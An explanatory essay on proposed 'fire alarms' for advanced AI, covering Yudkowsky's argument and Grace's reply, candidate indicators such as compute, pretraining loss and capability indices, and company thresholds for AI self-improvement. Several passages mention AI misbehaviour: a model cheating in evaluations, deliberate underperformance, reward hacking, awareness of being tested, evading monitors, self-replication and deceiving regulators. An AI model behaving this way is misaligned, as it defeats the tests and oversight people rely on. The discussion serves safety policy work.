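# Fire alarms for advanced AI: capability thresholds, self-improvement triggers and an AI test ban treaty

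## What a fire alarm for AI is

A fire alarm for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is a signal, agreed in advance, that AI development has become dangerous enough for companies and governments to act at once. Under most proposals, they would halt some defined kind of development until certain conditions hold. Under milder proposals, they would pursue pacing, which means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Some AI companies have written partial versions of an alarm into their safety policies, and researchers have drafted international versions.

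The proposals concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at any given time, and the systems that may follow them. The main worry behind them is superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. One route to it is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build more capable successors, which then do the same. The British mathematician I. J. Good made this argument in a 1965 article, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design still better ones. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence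 far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

A new generation of AI might take years of experiments or only a few weeks, and the argument does not establish which. The shorter the time, the less time there would be to respond to any signal. Common Dreams reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, speaks of a "feedback loop" in which the current generation of AI builds the next by itself.

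### The smoke-filled room

The comparison with a fire alarm comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, published it on its blog on 13 October 2017. The essay begins with an experiment in social psychology.

Bibb Latané and John Darley published the experiment in 1968. They asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a room that soon began to fill with smoke. Some students sat alone, some sat in groups of three who did not know about the smoke beforehand, and some each sat with two confederates who had been told to ignore it. Of the students alone, 75 percent reported the smoke. Somebody reported it in only three of the eight groups of three, or 38 percent, and some groups stayed until they were coughing. Of the students with confederates, 10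 percent reported it. If each member of a group of three had independently had the same 75 percent chance of reporting the smoke as a student alone, somebody would have reported it in about 98 percent of the groups (1 − 0.25³), rather than 38 percent.

Yudkowsky's explanation is pluralistic ignorance. Each person is privately uneasy but tries to look calm while checking how the others react, so everyone sees only people who look calm.

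Later research supports the general finding that people are less likely to act when others are present. *Encouraging bystander helping behaviour in a violent incident*, a virtual-reality study, describes the effect as verified many times and cites a meta-analysis of 105 studies. The effect on whether the victim gets help at all is less certain. The psychologist Daniel Stalder reanalysed an earlier meta-analysis of helping behaviour and found that, where bystanders could communicate little, a victim was more likely to get help from a group than from one person. A group contains more people who might act, and sometimes that outweighs each member's reluctance, though it did not in the smoke-filled room experiment.

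### Why Yudkowsky expected no alarm

Yudkowsky points out that a ringing fire alarm is weak evidence of fire. He could not recall ever leaving a building because of an alarm and finding a real fire, and smoke under a door is a stronger sign. Yet people leave when the alarm rings and hesitate when they see smoke. He attributes the difference to common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Once the alarm has rung, people can leave without risking looking foolish. If he is right, people hesitate over smoke mostly because they fear other people's judgement, even though the hesitation feels to them like doubt about the fire.

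Yudkowsky then turned to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Some people argued in 2017 that AGI was too distant for useful safety research and that this research could wait until AGI was near. He asked what event would show that it was near. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and the brothers helped build the first aeroplane two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw one. Wright and Fermi were the people who knew most, so anyone outside the leading project would have seen fewer signs that success was near.

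The difficulty of the work doesn't give any warning either. Yudkowsky estimated that one graduate student could do in a week anything that the whole field could do with neural networks some five years earlier. Researchers at the frontier never notice the work getting easier, because their employers pay them to work on whatever is still hard. He also doubted that confident forecasts rested on any model of progress. At a conference where a panel of eminent researchers had mostly agreed that AGI was far off, he asked them to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident nobody could achieve within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers. He also cited a survey in which researchers gave even odds that all occupations would be fully automated within 121 years, while colleagues who were asked a slightly different question, about all tasks, said 44 years.

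The last step in the argument is that people can always interpret an AI milestone as evidence that the task was easier than they had thought. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, observers learned something about progress in AI, but they also learned that chess was easier to mechanise than they had expected. Yudkowsky took the victories of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as a sign of fairly general methods, but he conceded that nobody could know whether they meant AGI within ten years. He wrote that there would be smoke, but always arguable smoke. In his view, no sign short of a running AGI would produce common knowledge that it was time to act, and people waiting for one would wait until it was too late.

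Events since then have supported his view of milestones. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, an explainer for newcomers, lists feats that people once proposed as signs of imminent AGI, including chess, Go, the Turing test, making art and driving cars. AI has now achieved them, but none came to be widely seen as such a sign.

### What survives Grace's reply

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, responded in *Beyond fire alarms* (Grace, 2021). She agrees with about half of the essay, but disputes its account of how alarms work and the idea that people stay paralysed until one rings.

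Grace argues that real fire alarms often fail to move people. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a participant among actors stays put while a smoke alarm sounds. A 1979 fire at the Woolworths store in Manchester killed ten people, all of them in the restaurant, where some diners reportedly wanted to finish their meals, though Grace is unsure how well the evidence supports that explanation. *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments* reports stronger evidence from a controlled experiment at Brown University, in which an unannounced fire alarm went off while participants worked on a dummy task. Of the participants who were alone, 26 of 50 walked to the exit, compared with 9 of 50 who were with a confederate who ignored the alarm and 38 of 50 who were with one who left. Half of the participants were in a virtual copy of the room, where a passive confederate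 held people back less, so the pooled figure of 9 probably understates the effect in a real room.

These numbers fit poorly with Yudkowsky's account. Everyone in the room could hear the bell and knew that the other person could hear it too, yet the companion's behaviour still had a large effect on the outcome.

Grace thinks alarms help mainly in more ordinary ways. They wake people who are asleep, and they give a cautious person something to point to besides their own judgement. In schools and dormitories they carry the authority of whoever wrote the evacuation rule, who did so calmly, at a distance, and with no reason to fear looking scared. She also notes that societies have often acted on dangers without a single decisive signal. Concern about the ozone layer, for example, began with a few people, an American scientific report in 1976 strengthened their case, and bans on the chemicals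 responsible followed. On her model, worry builds as people test their impressions on one another, and being in a group slows this process but does not stop it.

She even questions whether shame about fear explains the silence. The students who failed to report the smoke said afterwards that they had not believed it was a fire. They took it for steam or smog, and two suggested it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. People are similarly reluctant to correct a professor's equation in front of a class, where fear is not involved.

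Yudkowsky's claim about natural events still stands. Grace is agnostic about whether some development in AI will serve as an alarm, but she agrees that a particular development is unlikely to create common knowledge, since each worries some people and leaves others unmoved. The claim that little will change before AGI is weaker. In September 2026, US senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, even though there had been no agreed alarm. That looks more like Grace's ratchet than like a room of people sitting still, though Grace suspects the ratchet will be too slow for AI.

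Her most useful observation for anyone designing a scheme is that people had to build fire alarms. They chose a level of smoke, attached a siren and taught everyone what to do on hearing it. For AI, she likewise recommends finding measurable benchmarks before anyone has a stake in the results, measuring them carefully, publishing how far AI is from reaching them, and getting authorities to agree on precautions in advance.

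### The four parts of a built alarm

A fire alarm for AI needs an indicator, a threshold, someone or something to monitor the indicator, and a response. In a house, the indicator is smoke, the threshold is the density of smoke that sets off the detector, the detector does the monitoring, and the response is to leave the house.

The indicator is the quantity or event that the alarm monitors. For AI, the easiest indicator to count is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after its first stage of training, so lower is better. A capability evaluation directly tests what a model can do, to inform a safety decision. One family of these tests estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes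 with a 50% success rate. For recursive self-improvement, the natural indicator is AI research acceleration, which is how many times faster AI progresses because AI does part of the research.

The threshold is the value at which the alarm sounds. An indicator and a threshold tied to a stated response make a trigger. An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated measure if a stated capability appears. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an appeal whose signatories include Nobel laureates and former heads of state, quotes one such commitment, in which OpenAI promises to "halt further development" of models above a critical level of skill at cyberattack until it has specified adequate safeguards. Cyberattack skill is the indicator, the critical level is the threshold, and the halt is the response. OpenAI reads the indicator itself and has an obvious interest in the result. The appeal also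 notes that the companies would have to harmonise their definitions of critical capabilities. Until they do, one company's alarm gives the others no reason to act.

A treaty can supply the same parts for states. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposes a Moratorium Threshold and a Danger Threshold, with regulation for developers who go above the second. Governments would build and test the means to detect and halt dangerous development quickly, much as a school holds fire drills. Miotti and Wasil acknowledge that both thresholds will have to come down over time, because better algorithms get more capability from the same compute.

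AlphaGo's victory had only some of the parts of a fire alarm. It was public and nobody disputed the score, but no one had agreed beforehand what a win at Go would mean, and no action depended on it.

### Warning shots, red lines and bans

A warning shot is a harmful or alarming incident that shows a danger before it becomes catastrophic. The explainer on AGI fire alarms gives the example of an AI trying to break out of a lab. Its example of a fire alarm is an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, if people widely agreed beforehand that human-level reasoning would soon follow. A warning shot arrives unscheduled and without such agreement, so people must then argue about what it meant and what to do, possibly with damage already done. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Andrea Miotti (2026) now argues for an immediate prohibition and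 urges governments to act before another warning shot.

A red line is a capability or behaviour that no AI system may reach or show. An alarm can be set at the red line, or well short of it to leave room to stop.

An alarm lets development continue until an indicator crosses a threshold, whereas a ban in force from the start makes development unlawful already, and any evidence bears on whether to lift it. The Sanders bill is a ban of this type, and according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) it came with a renewed demand for a pause on advanced AI development. The boundary is not always sharp. When the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* appeared in October 2025, the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in support that this was no ban "in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate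 safety measures. A ban may also contain numerical thresholds, but these apply continuously, whereas an alarm's threshold changes what people must do once it is crossed.

An AI test ban is an international agreement not to train or develop AI systems beyond a stated limit, modelled on the bans on nuclear test explosions. Most of the drafts follow that model without using the name. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and Barnett, 2026) sets limits on training in FLOP and would verify them by tracking AI chips. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published online to accompany Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is more explicit about the model, since the notes to its *Article IV*, on AI training, cite the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963.

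## Choosing what the alarm measures

The main candidates for what an alarm should measure are training compute, pretraining loss, composite capability indices, dangerous capabilities and harmful incidents. These become available at different stages of a model's life. Earlier measurements generally leave more time to stop but are less reliable guides to the danger.

| Indicator | What it measures | Earliest reading | Who can take the reading |
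|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Arithmetic operations used in training | Before training starts, from the plan for the run | The developer and, roughly, whoever owns the chips |
| Pretraining loss | Error in predicting unseen text | During pretraining | The developer, or an evaluator working inside the company |
| Composite capability index | Overall performance on many benchmarks | After training | Anyone who can run the model |
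| Dangerous capabilities | Ability to do a specific harmful task | After training, or on a partly trained version | The developer and outside testers with access |
| Harmful incidents | Damage and near misses | Once somebody uses the model, inside or outside the company | The people affected, the developer, and authorities who hear of it |

### Training compute

Before starting a training run, a developer can work out its compute by multiplying the number of chips, the operations each chip can perform per second, the share of that speed the run will achieve, and the run's length in seconds. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so 25,000 of them running for 100 days at 40 percent of full speed perform about 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The owner of the data centre can make the same estimate without seeing the model. Outsiders can't get a number this early from any other indicator,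 which helps explain why lawmakers chose compute. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10²⁶ FLOP to define a frontier model, and the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP.

A developer can stay under a limit on single training runs by moving work out of the run. It can spend the compute on experiments that find better methods, or have a large model write training data for a smaller one. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would therefore limit all the compute that a company spends on improving capabilities. They want a definition that still works when companies relabel their activities to escape it, so they would rather count a harmless activity by mistake than miss one that speeds up progress. The most robust definition would count everything an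 AI company does, but they stop short of that, partly so that companies can put their remaining compute into safety work. Under their definition, an auditor has to go inside the company and judge what each job is for.

### Why a fixed ceiling loosens

Even if every developer is honest, a fixed compute ceiling permits more capable models each year as algorithms improve, as Miotti and Wasil acknowledged of their own thresholds. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year. If that rate holds, a training run of C FLOP t years from now will produce a model as capable as one that takes C × 6ᵗ FLOP to train today.

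Suppose governments fix the ceiling at 10²⁴ FLOP. If training efficiency improves sixfold each year, it will have improved by a factor of 6² = 36 after two years, so a developer could lawfully train a model that would take 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. To hold the best lawful model at its present level, governments would have to cut the ceiling to 10²⁴ ÷ 36, or about 2.8 × 10²² FLOP, over those two years, halving it roughly every four and a half months.

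Cuts this large would extend the rule to much smaller computers. On the assumptions used above, reaching 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days takes about 290 H100s, but reaching 2.8 × 10²² FLOP takes only a single server with eight. The right size for the cut is also uncertain. The ceiling after two years would be 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP with threefold annual growth and 10²² FLOP with tenfold, so governments that disagreed about the growth rate would soon differ on the limit by a factor of about ten.

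Past growth may also be a poor guide. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the nonprofit evaluator METR, found that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. A halt might instead slow progress, since researchers need chips to test new methods.

Training compute is already an unreliable measure of a model's capability. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) points out that this count includes the training that follows pretraining.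 Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, went further the same day. He wrote that as research becomes more productive, a developer may be able to stay at the frontier without a single run above 10²⁶ FLOP, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet Synced (机器之心). Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, but much of it now goes into experiments, synthetic data and later stages of training.

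A model can therefore lead the field and still fall below the threshold in the two American laws. McCandlish said that relying on 10²⁶ operations alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation. Since June Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers, the same as Europe's. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to bring more Claude models under the rules, so some of them evidently used between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations.

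At sixfold annual growth, however, a tenfold cut offsets only about 15 months of progress (log 10 ÷ log 6 ≈ 1.3 years), and the European threshold is becoming outdated at the same rate. McCandlish also believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors. If so, two companies using the same amount of compute in the same month could produce models with different capabilities.

### Pretraining loss and the proposal for common limits

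An alarm that measures loss doesn't need to be adjusted for better algorithms, because a new method that gets more out of the same chips lowers the loss.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a huge body of text. To measure the loss, the developer runs the model on text it has not seen, records the probability p it gave to each correct token, and averages the negative logarithms: L = −(1/N) Σ ln p, where N is the number of tokens. Perplexity is e^L. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a loss of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4.

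OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed this measure on 22 November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argues that modern AI's many techniques mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. He published OpenAI's figures, although they help competitors, and proposed "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Each company would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a particular milestone.

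According to 机器之心's summary of his case, loss captures broad capability in one number and, unlike ordinary benchmarks, does not max out. It may also reveal abilities nobody has tested for yet, and a developer can measure it before the riskier later stages of training begin.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main readings. GPT-3.5 stood at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68. OpenAI's unreleased model of November 2026 had already reached 0.732. At the 2026 rate of decline in Cotra and Denain's fit, 0.156 a year, the company would get to 0.70 in about two and a half months.

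At that point, there is little time to agree on a limit and little basis for choosing one. Yudkowsky commented on the data that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

### Kaplan's reply

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in return. He considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

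Pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning (RL), the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. RL can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. Kaplan compared loss with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. The table shows the figures that 机器之心 took from Kaplan's charts beside the public scores from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different scales, so losses are comparable only within each company.

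| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's public index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.6 |

Under a limit at 0.89, OpenAI could have built o3 but not GPT-4.5, the weaker model. That ranking does not depend on Anthropic's scoring, since Epoch AI's uncertainty range for o3 (143.9 to 148.9) is entirely above its range for GPT-4.5 (131.4 to 139.3). Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. An alarm based only on loss would not have gone off during the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer.

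Kaplan also expects developers to game a limit on loss, because they would lose almost nothing by doing so. They could change how they reduce the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) towards the end of pretraining, or add a second training objective. Either change can raise the measured loss without weakening the finished model, and customers do not pay for low loss. A company that wanted to look weaker on a capability index would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results.

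Capping pretraining also poses a safety risk, because companies would have reason to apply heavier RL to smaller pretrained models. Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises, and a scoring flaw in even one can teach a model to pursue a high score instead of doing the task as intended.

Kaplan's evidence that strong pretraining is the safer route comes from four Claude models that went through later training together. In an automated audit, the score for misaligned behaviour fell as the pretrained model grew larger and stronger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Four models from one company are weak evidence, which Kaplan calls preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, which could explain some of its good behaviour.

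OpenAI has found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning. This is also a risk, because it leaves monitors less to read. Kaplan accepts this but argues that the models used as monitors will improve too.

"Common" limits also need a common scale. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI measures loss on text from its own codebase and Anthropic on its own data, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. Companies also split text into tokens differently. They could remove that difference by measuring loss per byte, but they would still have to agree on which text to use.

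Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index measured after all training, tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Evaluators embedded in the companies would check the figures for unreleased models. Since Pachocki also wants limits based partly on other measurements, he and Kaplan differ mainly over how much to rely on loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also calls for more attention to how much of the development work AI does and to whether people are getting better at monitoring it.

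### Composite capability indices

Kaplan prefers Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which is based on item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. The index assigns each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, choosing the values that best fit the known results. A model's expected score on a benchmark is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D))), which is 50 percent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Because models and benchmarks share one scale, a model doesn't have to take every test, and testers can switch to harder benchmarks once models answer nearly all of an older one correctly.

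An index of this kind reflects gains from any stage of training. Epoch AI found that the best score grew almost twice as fast in the two years to late 2025 as in the two years before. It dated the change to April 2024, around the time companies turned to reinforcement learning and reasoning models. OpenAI's loss curve did not steepen until February 2026, and METR has found no comparable jump in the index since then. An alarm set to detect acceleration would have sounded nearly two years earlier if it had measured the index instead of loss.

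The score does not clearly indicate how dangerous a model is. A regulator who learns that a model has reached 180 does not know whether it can help someone build a weapon. Ten points may not represent the same increase in ability at the top of the scale as at the bottom, because the scale depends on the statistical model and on which benchmarks exist.

Another weakness is that anyone who can run a model can test it, but companies often keep their strongest models private. Anthropic's best internal model in November 2026 scored 186.3 on the company's index, while its best public model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4, so an outsider's reading would have been nearly seven points too low.

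Outsiders also can't simply adopt the company's numbers. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of online notes on the index, Anthropic's version uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, which makes its scores hard to compare directly with the public ones. The two versions give nearly the same scores for the older models in the table above. A company that wanted a lower score could choose benchmarks on which its model does badly, or test the model with less time and fewer tools than customers have.

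### Dangerous capabilities

A designer can start from a specific harm, rather than a general score, and set the alarm at the capability that would make that harm possible. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Karnofsky (2024) calls such capabilities tripwires and offers criteria for choosing them. There should be a plausible account of how a widely available model with the capability would endanger society. The precautions should be hard enough to need preparation, because companies can adopt easy ones straight away. The capability should also be one that might arrive fairly soon, and its description should be clear enough to guide the design of a test.

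The potential damage without precautions must also be very high. Karnofsky looked for a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion. Even if AI made fraud much easier, the losses might never grow large enough to meet this criterion, because banks would respond to early cases by investing in detection.

Six candidates met the criteria, at least provisionally:

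- guiding a non-expert through making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon
- helping a state with moderate resources to field far more damaging weapons of those kinds
- making professional persuasion far cheaper for the effect it achieves
- greatly strengthening the cyber operations of a state with moderate resources
- greatly speeding up the discovery or use of valuable new software vulnerabilities
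- automating AI research, or greatly accelerating it

In 2024, companies mostly used easy proxies, such as questions about chemical and biological weapons, to test whether a model could help non-experts cause harm. A model that does badly on these is far from the tripwire, but one that does well might still be unable to guide an amateur through the whole job, so easy tests can't establish whether the more capable models are dangerous.

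Karnofsky therefore pairs each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. For this tripwire, the model would have to lead an amateur from start to finish through a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. If it succeeded, no practical test could rule the capability out, and Karnofsky thinks the company should act as though the model had it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a related method in which novices work through a simulated sequence of steps with and without the model, and testers compare their success rates.

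Such trials are slow and expensive, and they come late. A developer may also distort the results by making too little effort to draw out what the model can do, and a model may distort them by deliberately doing badly. When METR assessed GPT-5 in 2025, it had AI review the model's written reasoning. It judged deliberate underperformance unlikely but caught the model cheating many times (METR, *Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also found, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

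Scientists and public figures have drawn up lists of red lines that cover similar risks. In March 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, issued a consensus statement in Beijing that set out five red lines. The signatories said that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, unduly increase its own power, substantially help design weapons of mass destruction, or carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. They also said that no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross those four lines.

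Testers can check whether a model can help with weapons or cyberattacks much as they would check for Karnofsky's tripwires. An alarm for an "undue" increase in power is harder to build, because people would have to agree in each case on whether the increase was undue. The line against deception protects the alarm itself, because testers could not trust any of their other results for a model that had crossed that line.

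The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025, asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, with robust means of enforcement. It left the choice of lines to governments but offered examples. Some concern what AI systems do, such as replicating themselves, and others concern what people do with them, such as mass surveillance or giving them authority to launch nuclear weapons. The examples about use need no alarm on AI development, because a government can forbid letting a machine launch missiles without measuring how capable the machine is.

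### Harmful incidents

Incidents are the most direct evidence of danger, and using them as an alarm requires no theory about what a test score means. They work best for harms that start small and grow, such as fraud, because early cases give people time to respond. With an engineered pandemic, the first incident could be the catastrophe the alarm was meant to prevent.

The developer is often the first to know about an incident, and has reasons to keep quiet or to call it a customer's misuse. Reporting laws reduce this discretion. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and the RAISE Act gives them 72 hours. But a reporting duty that applies only above a compute threshold has the same gaps as the threshold, and the Hugging Face incident fell into one of them. The number of incidents counted also depends on how hard people look, so a rise may reflect better reporting.

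### Which indicator for which purpose

Compute is best suited to deciding whose models to inspect. A false alarm then leads only to some paperwork and testing, so regulators can set the threshold low and lower it on a schedule. Compute is much less suited to deciding when to halt, because a fixed number of FLOP corresponds to a more capable model every year.

Training loss is a suitable measure for a company monitoring its own training. A sudden drop is a reason to bring forward tests, tighten security or pause before reinforcement learning begins. For pacing the whole industry, a capability index measured after all training is better, because companies have a commercial reason not to look weak on it. The index would have to cover unreleased models, so outside evaluators would need access to them.

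A halt needs a reason that people outside the field can understand, such as a specific dangerous capability with a test agreed in advance. The tests are slow and come late, so the threshold should be set some way short of the capability itself. Incidents are most useful for correcting the other indicators. If a model that stayed below every threshold causes serious harm, that is evidence that the thresholds are too high.

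A scheme that uses several indicators also needs a rule for combining them. If any one of them can set off the alarm, a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 and a limit on the index could have stopped o3. If all of them must reach their limits, the alarm sounds only when the slowest one does, and a company can prevent it by gaming just one. AI research acceleration remains the most direct indicator of recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* begins to measure this by tracking how much of the company's research is done by AI.

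## Setting a threshold for self-improvement

Most of the capabilities on the lists of tripwires and red lines are dangerous because of what somebody could do with them, but automated AI research is dangerous mainly because recursive self-improvement could bring all the others sooner and leave less time to respond to each one. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic justifies its own threshold on the grounds that AI research alone could speed up progress until every other threat on its list develops "very quickly".

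Suppose a new generation of AI takes 20 weeks to develop, and each generation speeds up research enough that the next takes 80 percent as long. Work on the fifth generation, the first to take less than half the original time, would begin after 59 weeks. Work on the ninth, the first to take less than a fifth, would begin only 24 weeks later. A government that needed a year to act on a doubling of speed would still be preparing when the speed had increased fivefold.

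The loop might also fail to speed up progress, because if each improvement is harder to find than the last, extra research by AI may only keep progress steady. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, accept that a dramatic acceleration may never come. They also estimate that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare. At five times the 2024 pace, two years would bring ten years' worth of progress, so a company that waits for proof of the loop will probably start preparing too late.

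### What the companies have promised

OpenAI used to treat self-improvement as part of a broader category called model autonomy. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives it its own category, because a "hard-to-track rapid acceleration" in capabilities is a distinct danger. OpenAI moved the other parts of the old category, such as a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, to a list of risks it is still researching. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

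The framework has two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what those researchers had in 2024. OpenAI then promises stronger security controls. A model reaches Critical when it is capable of "fully automated AI R&D", and OpenAI accepts either a leading or a lagging indicator of this. The leading indicator is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The lagging indicator is a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace held "sustainably for several months".

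If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI promises the same halt as for cyberattack skill, lasting until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, this promise lets the halt end once OpenAI has written those measures down, but elsewhere in the framework OpenAI commits to having sufficient safeguards in place while it develops such a model. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and recommends a response, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject.

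Anthropic's threshold is lower, but crossing it does not automatically stop anything. Version 3.4 of the policy took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. A company meets the threshold if its models could "fully substitute" for all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also can meet the threshold if it observes or expects AI capabilities improving twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate Anthropic has seen without such help over at least three model generations. For this second route, it must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

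Anthropic defines the doubling by the progress achieved. If compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, so a year at double the pace would bring an 81-fold gain (9²). Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the pace, since twice the research input may not produce twice the progress.

The company has rewritten this threshold repeatedly:

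- In October 2024 it added a threshold for AI systems that could significantly advance AI development.
- In March 2025 it split that into two levels, one for automating the work of entry-level researchers and one for dramatic acceleration.
- In February 2026 version 3.0 described the acceleration as compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one.
- In April 2026 it clarified that this meant doubling the progress in AI capabilities, after readers pointed out that the wording could also mean doubling researchers' productivity.
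- In July 2026 it ruled out cases in which progress is steady or slowing, even if it would be far slower without AI.

With the last change, Anthropic admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Anthropic has changed its promised response to reaching a threshold more than the threshold itself. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. It dropped that unconditional promise in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers stopped alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now plans to log all critical AI development activity and have AI search the logs for threats, run ambitious security projects, test its models' alignment systematically, and publish risk reports that outsiders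 review. It promises to delay development only under certain conditions. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparably capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until it can make one as strong.

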